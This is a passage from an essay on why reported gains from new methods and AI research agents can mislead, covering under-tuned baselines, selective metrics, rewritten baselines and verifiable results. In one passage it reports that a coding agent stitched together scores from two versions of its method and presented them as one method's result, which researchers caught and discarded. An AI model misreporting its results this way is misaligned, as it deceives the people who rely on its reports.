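Most of the shift came from the instruction to search. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was probably true, rather than probably false, had a modest effect. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from the two personas told to search, compared with 21 to 23% from the others. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it.

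Suwannik's prompt was also an instruction to search until something worked, so it is closer to the searching personas than to a hopeful description of the hypothesis. But Suwannik didn't tell the agent to hide anything or avoid held-out data, and trying many versions of a program is a legitimate way to find a better one, so the shifts of 34 and 66 points can't be carried over to the eleven papers. However, the analysts in Bertran and colleagues' study had less freedom in one respect, because they couldn't choose the dataset or the quantity to measure.

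Another test by Bertran and colleagues suggests that giving agents a documented method can limit the spread. They gave agents the method of one of the human football teams and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. Their estimates clustered around the team's original figure. An agent with a precise specification has less room to reach a convenient answer, and the specification in Suwannik's study left the metric and dataset open.

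### When a promising target misleads

Choosing a promising target is ordinary research practice. An engineer who wants a faster program starts with its slowest part, and nobody objects that this leaves out the other parts. Ullmann and colleagues agree that researchers may look for situations in which a new algorithm does well, since no clustering algorithm can perform best everywhere, as long as they report how they found those situations and what happened in others. Jelizarow and colleagues similarly accept that nobody expects a researcher to concentrate on settings in which every method does equally badly.

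Methods that were evaluated selectively can still be real improvements. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) compared how new methods performed in the papers that introduced them with how they performed in later studies by neutral researchers. According to Ullmann and colleagues, the new methods won less often in the neutral studies but still beat more than half of the competitors they were paired with.

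The choice of metric misleads readers when they take a gain on one metric for a gain in the method as a whole. A spam filter can catch more spam by deleting more mail of every kind. A fresh test would confirm its higher detection rate, but most users would be worse off. Suwannik's agent reported that, for each of eleven papers, it found at least one metric and one dataset on which its program scored higher. That may be all a user needs to know if the program returns identical output in less time. It is much less informative when the chosen metric can improve at the expense of another, as Suwannik says happened in some of the experiments.

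## Under-tuned baselines in computational science

A new method can beat an old one on every metric and dataset by more than the noise floor, and do so again on fresh data, yet be no better if the old method wasn't run at its best. Most algorithms have settings that someone has to choose, such as how much a neural network's weights change in response to an error, and a good choice can matter more than the algorithm. The **tuning budget** is the number of settings tried, or the compute used to try them.

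### How a larger budget creates a gain

Suppose a spam filter's accuracy depends only on its settings and is measured without noise. Half the possible settings give 76% accuracy, 40% give 80%, and 10% give 84%. A researcher tries settings at random and keeps the best. The table shows the average accuracy this reaches.

| Settings tried | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% |
| 2 | 79.8% |
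| 10 | 82.6% |
| 20 | 83.5% |
| 50 | 84.0% |

Suppose the researcher renames this filter, then tries 50 settings for the "new" version and two for the old one. The new version scores 4.2 points higher on average, although the two are the same program.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers publish this curve instead of a single best score. If V is the score of a randomly chosen setting, the expected best of n tries is

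E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over every possible score v. The first term is the probability that all n tries score v or less. Subtracting the probability that they all score below v leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. With two tries of the spam filter, the best is 84% with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, 80% with probability 0.9² − 0.5² = 0.56, and 76% with probability 0.25, which averages 79.8%.

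The same arithmetic produces the winner's curse, but the extra points from tuning are real rather than luck. A filter that scores 84% because of its settings will also score 84% on held-out mail, so a fresh test will show the same gain. Someone who runs the old filter with poor settings would benefit from switching, but would benefit just as much from tuning the old filter. Someone has to give the baseline more trials to expose the false comparison. If scores across settings follow a normal distribution, a method given 50 trials will beat an identical one given two by about 1.7 standard deviations on average.

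Dodge and colleagues estimate the curve from trials that researchers have already run, so it requires no extra compute. In one example, they tried 50 random settings for each of two programs that classify sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network with fewer than ten trials, but lower expected accuracy with more. Two careful researchers who each gave both methods the same number of trials could therefore still disagree about which is better, if one used five trials per method and the other used 50.

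Their estimate is slightly too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. The estimate assumes that a researcher could draw the same recorded trial twice, and a repeated trial can't improve the best score. For a budget of n trials, averaging the best score over every set of n different recorded trials removes the bias. In a simulation with 25 recorded trials, the bias led the original estimate to rank the worse of two networks first at budgets of 20 to 25.

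A baseline can be weak for four reasons. Researchers may give it too small a tuning budget, choose an outdated method when a specialist would use a better existing one for the task, compare the two methods at unequal accuracy or on unequal hardware, or copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper without running it. A paper can have several of these faults at once.

### Untuned settings

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, and AdamW is the standard one for language models. Many researchers have proposed replacements and claimed that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these replacements against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. In that study, a speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 1.4 times as much training text as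 the replacement to reach the same prediction error.

To tune each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it clearly reduced the error, and repeated this until no change helped. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted good settings for those from the smaller ones. For AdamW, they checked the prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and it was very close.

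Many of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. A new optimizer no better than a tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared twice as fast as the usual baseline.

After equal tuning, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Speedups were largest on the smallest models and fell to about 1.3 times at around half a billion parameters and about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that largest size, the rivals no longer improved benchmark performance. AdamW averaged 67.2% over ten benchmarks, and Muon, one of the fastest new optimizers, averaged 67.0%. Soap's developers, one of the few teams that had tuned AdamW separately, had claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, the closest of the published claims to what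 Wen and colleagues measured.

Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either. The best value for weight decay, one of these settings, is about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value is not the best for at least one of them. Tuning each optimizer separately can also fail. Sophia is another rival to AdamW, and its developers searched for AdamW's best learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate much lower than it normally is.

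Studies disagree about whether the speedup shrinks as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that poorly chosen settings on large models explain much of the disagreement. They worked out how the settings of Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, should change with model size. With those rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Small tuning errors matter because a 2% change in prediction error can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated compute.

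More recently, *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also reported gains over AdamW, with Muon mostly 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast and Soap 1.3 to 1.7 times. These figures come from varying the amount of training data per parameter, so they don't show whether the gains hold as models grow. But in all three studies, the best new optimizers beat AdamW. Better tuning reduced the gains originally claimed but didn't eliminate them. A re-evaluation can also be unfair if it tunes the new optimizer badly.

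Other reported gains have almost disappeared after tuning. LoRA adapts a language model by training only a small set of added weights, and researchers have published many variants that are supposed to improve on it. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 gave results for a single fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned all three of the settings the review checked. The study also compared nine variants with plain LoRA over a wide range of learning rates. Once tuned, all ten methods came within one or two per cent of each other. On one small model, the gap between the best and the worst was 0.84 percentage points.

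The variants had looked better because they need different learning rates. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on a set of school mathematics problems at a very low learning rate, while plain LoRA scored 52.8%. LoRA-GA starts with a learning signal about 100 times stronger, so it can make progress at a rate that is too low for plain LoRA. But at its own best rate, plain LoRA outscored most of the variants in the study. Repeating the comparison at the low rate would reproduce the 11-point lead without showing which method is better.

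### Unequal accuracy and outdated comparators

The most detailed count of weak baselines comes from physics. Engineers simulate the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, and many research groups have trained neural networks to solve them faster. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed the claimed speedups for equations related to fluids.

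They began by going through the titles of everything that researchers they knew in the field had published since 2016. They then checked every article that cited either of two key papers, and added the co-authors of each relevant article to their list of researchers. This produced 358 candidates, of which 82 compared the speed of a neural method with that of a standard one. Researchers claimed that the neural method was faster in 76 of the 82. It was slower in four, and the results were mixed in two.

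McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules to the main claim of each of the 76 articles. First, the methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers often ran the standard solver on a fine grid to produce training data, then compared its running time with that of a less accurate neural network. By that measure, even the standard solver becomes far faster when run on a coarse grid. Second, the standard method must be efficient for the equation in question, because some old methods are hundreds of times slower than the best available.

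In 60 of the 76 articles (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful and 14 passed. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether an article satisfied a rule, they usually passed it, so harsh marking probably didn't inflate the count. The count still depends on their judgment of which solvers are efficient.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. In seven, the standard solver now beat the neural network. One claimed speedup of 24 times became a tenfold slowdown, and another of 80 times became a slight slowdown. In the most cited article, the speedup fell from about a thousandfold to sevenfold, which is still useful. They mostly picked well-known articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

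A speedup of a thousand times is too large to be noise, but it can still come from a slow comparator. McGreivy and Hakim found that the articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains. Even when a result is too big to be luck, readers need to know what the program was faster than. Suwannik's thousandfold speedup in image segmentation, for example, may be entirely real as a comparison with the published code and still leave open how the new program compares with the fastest existing one.

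Weak baselines turn losses into apparent wins, and selective reporting hides many of the remaining losses. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled abstracts from research on solving partial differential equations with machine learning. Of the 232 that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. They also sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be much slower than standard solvers at this task. Only five of those abstracts compared the technique's speed with a standard solver's. Among the 76 abstracts that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 made that comparison.

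The 8% and 80% figures are not fully comparable, because McGreivy and Hakim admitted an article to the main review only if it compared speeds, and they set no such condition for the other group. It is still striking that 53 of the 60 articles in the second group contained no speed comparison anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call all this evidence of reporting bias, but not proof, and they don't extend their findings to other kinds of equations.

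Differences in hardware can distort a comparison, just as differences in accuracy can. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports on attempts to speed up the software that serves language models. One change cut the running time by a factor of 1.17 on one machine but by only 1.005 on another machine of the same model. A researcher who times a new program on one computer and takes the old program's time from another can't tell how much of the difference comes from the code. The choice of baseline mattered even more. One routine was 10.6 times as fast as the naive version that the search started from, but only twice as fast as a reasonable baseline.

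Researchers can easily forget to compare new methods with simple ones. In biology, several groups have trained large neural networks to predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes when an experimenter turns particular genes up or down. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven of these networks. To test predictions for changes to two genes at once, they used data on changes to 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained the networks on all the single genes and half of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits of the data.

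For pairs of genes, the baseline added together the effects of the two genes measured separately. It used no data on pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error. For single genes absent from the training data, the baselines were a small linear model and the average response over all the training genes. No network consistently beat either one.

The earlier papers did include comparisons, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think some of them were too easy to beat. One competing network was not designed to predict the effects of unseen genes. In another paper, the linear model seems to have been set up to predict no change for any unseen gene, which would make it a poor test of what a linear model can do.

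Later work has mostly agreed. *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, found that simple averages did about as well as established networks, and *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on a related task. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks with metrics on which the large networks do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. Their results show that the published evidence for the networks was weaker than it appeared, but they don't show that the networks are useless.

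Research on recommender systems had the same problem earlier. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers on new neural networks for recommending products, films or articles, all from four leading conferences. They could reproduce the results of only seven. They then compared these with simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a person already likes, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. They ran the neural networks with the best settings their developers had reported.

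Six of the seven networks often lost to the simple methods. On one dataset, the best method was to recommend the most popular items to everyone, which placed the right item in the top five suggestions 54% of the time, against 42% for the neural network. The seventh network clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

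The first of these studies also shows how a weak baseline spreads. Researchers had begun to use one of the seven networks as a standard baseline for new ones. But simple methods beat that network on one of its two datasets and a linear method beat it on the other, so outscoring it was poor evidence of progress. With baselines like this, a field can report improvements for years while older methods still perform better.

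### Scores copied without a run

Copying a score saves the work of running the old method, and it is harmless if the data, settings and measurement are the same, but readers usually can't check that. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) examined methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. In one recent paper, all 32 baseline scores in a block of the main table were identical to those in an earlier paper. The researchers said they had adopted the earlier paper's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that they had also copied its scores.

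Such numbers can differ widely between papers. For one method and one division of a dataset, two papers give accuracies of 94.2% and 81.8%. Podstawski thinks the two teams may have given the method different descriptions of the same items, and does not suspect that the method is unstable. A new method that scored 88% would look clearly worse than the first figure and clearly better than the second. The gap between the two figures is also larger than the 8% gain that Suwannik's agent reported in the same field, graph machine learning.

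Podstawski then ran low-compute baselines on the data from three studies, with 50 trials each, and compared them with the best score that each study reported for a method using a language model. The strongest of these baselines, which needs no language model, trailed by a median of only 2.3 points over 24 tasks. Yet the language-model methods were significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where a significance test was possible, and significantly worse on one. On Reddit posts they led by more than ten points. The comparison somewhat favored the language-model methods, because the score used for them was the highest of several on the test data. Many of the published gains were therefore real, though often small for the extra compute.

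### Is fair tuning too much to ask?

Researchers have two reasonable defences for tuning baselines less than their own methods. Tuning every baseline takes time and compute, and the people who invented a method know best how to run it, so using their recommended settings seems efficient and fair.

Tuning large models takes a lot of compute. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, used nearly a million GPU hours to tune ten methods that learn to control robots and play games from recorded examples. Few groups have that much compute, and Wen and colleagues had to extrapolate for their largest models. But in the recommender and network studies, 35 to 50 trials of methods that need little compute were enough to change the results. Programs of the kind Suwannik selected run within about 30 seconds, so trying 50 settings one after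 another would take at most about 25 minutes.

Building a simple baseline from scratch now takes little effort too. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers that each introduced a new neural network in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. They had Claude Opus 5 write one script per attempt, with no pretrained models, no GPU and at most 30 minutes to run. The scripts covered a median of 95.5% of the distance from a trivial guess's score to the published network's score, and on 12 tasks the typical script matched or beat the network.

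These baselines were not always simple, since almost a third of the scored scripts used a neural-network library. For most of the tasks, the agent could also read the score it had to match, and on six tasks its scripts covered less than half of the distance to that score. A scientist may also need the last few per cent that the new network provides. Even so, checking whether a simple method comes close takes only 30 minutes of ordinary computing, so computing time is no longer a good reason to leave that comparison out.

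A method's developers may know best how to run it. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers of the networks they tested to check the code for mistakes. The developers of one network sent a correction, but it made that network's results worse, so the published comparison uses the original code. The review makes it less likely that careless use explains the networks' poor results.

An inventor's recommended settings suit the problems the inventor worked on but do worse when the data change, and a baseline usually has to run on someone else's problems. Omi and colleagues ran several methods on a newer collection of datasets, first with the inventors' settings or tuning advice, adapted to those datasets, and then with settings they had tuned themselves. Tuning raised the scores substantially and changed the order of the methods, with IQL overtaking BCQ over 49 datasets.

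The defence also implies that researchers who know their own method best will find good settings for it more easily than for its rivals, so the comparison will favour the new method even when nobody intends it to. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) lists how 20 scientific papers had treated the baselines that its agents later tried to beat. In seven, the researchers had searched systematically for good settings, in three they had tuned the baseline on validation data, and in the other ten they had used fixed settings. An agent that beats one of those ten baselines may have found a better algorithm, or may only have done the tuning that the original researchers skipped.

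## Baselines when an AI agent runs the comparison

The weak baselines in physics and recommender research mostly arose when people ran someone else's method and had little reason to tune it. Suwannik's agent usually had to beat a stronger baseline, the score that inventors had published for their own method after tuning it. But a published result, particularly a running time, or a baseline that the agent has rewritten can also be too easy to beat.

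### Which way the bias runs

Published accuracy scores tend to be too high, because researchers often publish the best of several results. Suppose a spam filter truly sorts 80% of email correctly, each measurement has one point of noise, and its inventors train it with five seeds and publish the best score. On average, they will publish 81.2%. A new filter that truly scores 81% is one point better, but a single measurement of it will on average fall 0.2 points below the published score.

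An agent that makes many attempts can beat a published best-of-five score by luck, even though a single attempt would probably fail. If it writes 20 filters exactly as good as the published one, its best score has a 20/25, or 80%, chance of beating the best of the paper's five.

Running times are usually biased in the other direction, because the paper's computer is older than the agent's. Suppose a paper reports 60 seconds for a program that takes 30 seconds on the agent's computer, and the agent writes a version that takes 24. The new version is 2.5 times as fast as the printed time but only 1.25 times as fast as the old program on the same computer. Running the old code unchanged on the agent's computer would already appear to double the speed. The bias reverses if the original researchers used a powerful server and the agent runs on a laptop.

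Suwannik told the agent to stop once it beat the paper's "reported performance", but five of the eleven headline metrics are running times or latencies, which depend on the computer used. The agent also had instructions to run the old code first, which would allow a fair timing, but Suwannik mostly doesn't say whether a speedup is relative to the reported time or the rerun. If it is relative to the reported time, a computer twice as fast could explain all of a twofold speedup, though very little of a 193-fold one.

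### When the agent rewrites the baseline

If the original code is missing or doesn't run, the agent has to write its own version of the old method. For example, if the original C++ program takes two seconds, the agent's Python rewrite takes 40, and its new program takes five, the agent will measure an eightfold speedup even when it runs both of its programs on the same computer. Yet the new program takes 2.5 times as long as the original. Suwannik had the agent keep to the language of the original code, which removes one cause of this error. Depending on how well it is written, a rewrite in the same language can still be slower than the original, or faster and so harder to beat.

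Rewrites can lose accuracy too. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 a short description of a published method for learning new categories over time. The agent implemented the idea faithfully, but its version reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with the published 88.0%. An older method had reached 86.8%, so anyone who used the agent's version as the baseline would wrongly conclude that the older method was better than the newer one. The agent had no code or settings to work from, whereas Suwannik looked for papers with public code.

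*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce the central result of each of 100 machine learning papers, with one attempt per paper. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the original researchers had released their code, data and trained models, and 15% when they had released no code. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the main failure was that the agent wrote the method itself without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, the agent ran a faithful version and still missed the published score. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of those misses were the agent's fault, since chance, different hardware or an error in the paper could also be responsible. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so stronger agents may do better.

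A rewritten baseline is easier to beat if the rewrite is weak. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to turn recent papers into small research tasks. For each task, one agent wrote a simple starting program, and a second agent rewrote the paper's method without seeing the first agent's version of it. Four models then tried to beat the rewritten methods on 120 tasks, with three sessions of up to an hour each. At least one model succeeded on 68 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 65 and Claude Opus 5 on 63.

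Wang and colleagues scaled all scores so that the starting program gets 0 and an ideal solution gets 1. The median rewritten baseline scored 0.46 on the tasks where a model beat it and 0.76 on the tasks where none did. The lower-scoring baselines may have been poorly rewritten, or the original methods may have left a lot of room for improvement. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because Wang and colleagues simplified the tasks to save computing, so the original results no longer apply. A rewrite only had to beat the starting program to pass their checks. They therefore don't treat a win over a rewritten baseline as an advance on the original research problem.

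### Elaborate searches against simple ones

A claim that a search system works well needs another search method as its baseline. In code evolution systems, a language model repeatedly modifies and recombines earlier programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example, and ShinkaEvolve is a similar open-source system. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares such systems with two much simpler methods.

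The simpler baseline is random sampling, which sends the same prompt to the language model many times and keeps the best program. The other, sequential sampling, has the model write a batch of programs, then shows it a few that ran successfully and has it write another batch. Those few are picked at random, so how well a program performs matters only in the final choice.

| Problems | Limit for each method | Elaborate system | Random sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
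|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle machine-learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Heuristic optimisation | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

On the nine mathematical bounds problems, random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two, and lost on five. Sequential sampling won four, tied two, and lost three. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so these counts don't show that either simple method is better. Still, the results show that an elaborate system's good results are weak evidence that its added complexity helps until someone has tried a simple search with the same budget. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published bounds on four of the nine problems, although AlphaEvolve probably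 had a much larger budget.

Gideoni and colleagues took care not to disadvantage the elaborate system. All methods in the mathematical comparison used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and they adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive with the defaults. For the optimisation problems, they ran every method on identical machines and warned against comparing their scores with results from other hardware.

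The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for it includes the best known result and advice such as putting larger circles near the centre. With this prompt, it found its best packing in all three runs. With a prompt that only described the problem, it did so in one run out of three. Six runs are too few to be sure that the hints helped, because four successes in six runs would split this way one time in five even if the hints made no difference.

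The same hints made the simple methods worse. The sum of the radii fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for random sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Giving every method the same prompt can therefore be unfair, much as it is unfair to give every optimizer the same weight decay.

How people set up the problem could matter more than the search. AlphaEvolve lowered one bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, again for $20 each.

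In the fourth comparison, Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, another system called ADAS, and random sampling to design scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer one question. Each method selected the scaffold that scored best on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, with each question asked three times. All three selected scaffolds were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the 2025 competition. A majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, scored higher than all three.

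The 2025 questions were probably harder, since the majority vote also lost about five points. Each search lost more than five points beyond that, probably because of the winner's curse. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the 2024 test ten times, the chosen scaffolds scored lower than they had during the search. Random sampling's scaffold had at first seemed the best of the three, but with ten repeats it was no longer clearly better than ShinkaEvolve's. When the researchers retested random sampling's most promising candidates before choosing one, they got a better scaffold, about as good as the ten-answer vote.

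*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared language-model agents with conventional tuning programs at choosing the settings of a small language model. The conventional programs consistently did better within a fixed range of settings, but a hybrid of the two produced the best result.

A new mathematical bound is valid however someone found it, and Gideoni and colleagues point out that a discovery can be valuable without showing that the search method is good. Suwannik's study doesn't compare the agent with a simple search, so even if all eleven gains are real, it can't show that the agent's planning and note-taking contributed to them. Twenty independent programs from the same model would be a suitable control.

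### Fixed baselines and the original scoring scripts

Garikaparthi and colleagues removed much of the freedom Suwannik's agent had. They chose five papers honoured at major machine learning and language conferences in 2025. They kept the data, scoring scripts and older methods from each paper's code and removed the method the paper had introduced. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the best of the older ones on a main task fixed in advance. To check the setup, the researchers put the missing method back and got close to the published scores.

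The GPT-5 agent had three runs per task, each limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use. It beat the best older method in one run out of 15, by 11.5%. That run, on a task about explaining which parts of a time series had influenced a model's prediction, also beat the paper's own method.

The 11.5% is the average of the percentage changes in two metrics. One rose from 0.448 to 0.589, a gain of 31%, and the other fell from 0.573 to 0.525, a loss of 8%. An agent free to choose its metric could have reported only the 31% gain. It could also have claimed success on a second task, matching images with text. The best run on that task scored 70.0% at finding the right image for a text, just above the baseline's 69.9%, but did worse than the baseline at finding the right text for an image.

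Garikaparthi and colleagues' one in 15 is a count of runs, whereas Suwannik's eleven in eleven is a count of papers, sometimes with 20 or more runs per paper. Counted by paper, the GPT-5 agent in Garikaparthi and colleagues' study succeeded on one of five, or two of five if the metric can be chosen freely.

The remaining gap has several possible causes. Garikaparthi and colleagues' tasks often required hours of training on a GPU, while most of Suwannik's programs ran in seconds. Suwannik also used newer models. But Suwannik's agent had a harder job in one respect, because it usually had to beat the paper's own method rather than an older one, though it could read how that method worked.

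Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. Neither beat the best older method on any task. Claude Code came closest on the task of learning new categories, where it reached 98.5% of the score of the paper's own method, compared with 98.8% for the best older method.

Claude Code appeared to succeed at matching images with text because it combined scores from two versions of its method. One version scored 79.0% at finding text for an image and 0.1% at finding an image for a text, and the other scored 0.1% and 79.3%. The agent reported the 79.0% and the 79.3% as the results of a single method. Garikaparthi and colleagues discovered this when they checked the run, and threw the result out. A fixed baseline and the original scoring scripts had not prevented it.

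### Newer models against the original code

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on ten research projects about training or modifying AI models. The baseline was each project's original code, not a rewritten version or a result copied from a paper. An agent had four hours to improve each project's algorithm. The researchers then ran the original code and the agent's version on the same type of hardware, with the same 12-hour limit, and scored both with a test that the agent had never been able to run.

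Of 290 attempts by six models, 124 ended up worse than the original code, including 19 that produced no usable result. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the six, beat the original in 38 of its 50 attempts and had the same printed score in three more.

Claude Opus 5 made five of those 50 attempts on each project, at different levels of reasoning effort. It succeeded in 76% of the attempts. At least one attempt on every project beat the original code, so counting by project, as Suwannik does, gives ten successes out of ten. A perfect record across eleven small programs is therefore quite believable for a capable agent, but it can include lucky gains as well as solid ones.

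Two of the projects show the difference. In one, the trained model had to solve competition mathematics problems, and the original code scored 43.6%. Claude Opus 5's five attempts scored 42.1%, 43.2%, 44.9%, 44.0% and 39.2%. Two of these beat the original, so the project counts as a success, even though the five attempts averaged slightly less than the original, at 42.7%. In the other project, the task was to remove weights from a language model with as little damage as possible. The original code left the model with a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 53.4. All five attempts reduced it to between 13.0 and 13.4, an improvement that chance can't plausibly explain.

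Even a gain this consistent depends on how the baseline uses its time. Both programs had a 12-hour limit, but the original code removes weights once and stops, while one of the submissions that reached about 13 also retrained the remaining weights. The new program is clearly better than the old code, but testing whether it removes weights in a better way would require retraining the old program's output too.

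## Large speedups and exact solutions, where correctness matters more than noise

Some reported gains are too large to be luck, and others are exact results that anyone can verify. For both kinds, it hardly matters how many attempts failed first.

Suppose a program's running time varies between repeats with a standard deviation of about 5%, and an agent writes twenty versions that are all exactly as fast as the original. The lowest timing will be about 9% too low on average (1.87 × 5%), so the agent will report a speedup of 1.1 times. It would report about 1.2 times with a thousand versions and about 1.3 with a million. To look ten times as fast, a version would need a timing 90% too low, or 18 standard deviations.

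Real timing noise is also lopsided, because other software on the computer can slow a program down a lot, but nothing makes it run much faster than the processor allows. Lucky timings therefore exaggerate a new program's speed even less than this calculation suggests. A bigger worry is that an agent may time the old program only once, while the computer is busy with something else, which can make the old program look two or three times slower than it is. Timing both programs several times, alternating between them, mostly solves this.

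*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives a measured example of how little selection matters when a gain is large. Ganesan's system gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents up to an hour each to improve a solution, then scores the result with a program that the agents can't change. In one task, the agents redesigned a small matrix-multiplication circuit to use less energy while keeping its speed and outputs the same. In simulation, the best design cut the energy per operation from 578.9 to 128.8 femtojoules on the workload used to compare designs. On a second workload, which the agents never saw, it used 130.1 femtojoules. If the original circuit uses about the same energy on both workloads, the first result overstates the saving of about 78% by only about 0.2 percentage points.

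### Results that anyone can check

An exact gain can be small and still be certain. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that needs only 48 for complex matrices. A 2% improvement in running time or accuracy could easily be luck, but anyone can verify this reduction by expanding the formulas and checking that they give the right product.

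Similarly, to check a proposed packing of 26 circles in a square, someone only has to confirm that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. The packings the search discarded don't affect whether this one is valid.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Readers need those percentages to judge how good the system is, but the new constructions would be just as valid if the team had published only the successes.

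The clearest recent case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables or their negations and requires at least one of the three to hold. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets every condition. Exhaustive search tries all 2^n assignments. Impagliazzo and Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

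OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm replaces the exponent cn with one of order n · log log n / √(log n). This grows more slowly than n, so for any positive c, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the solutions.

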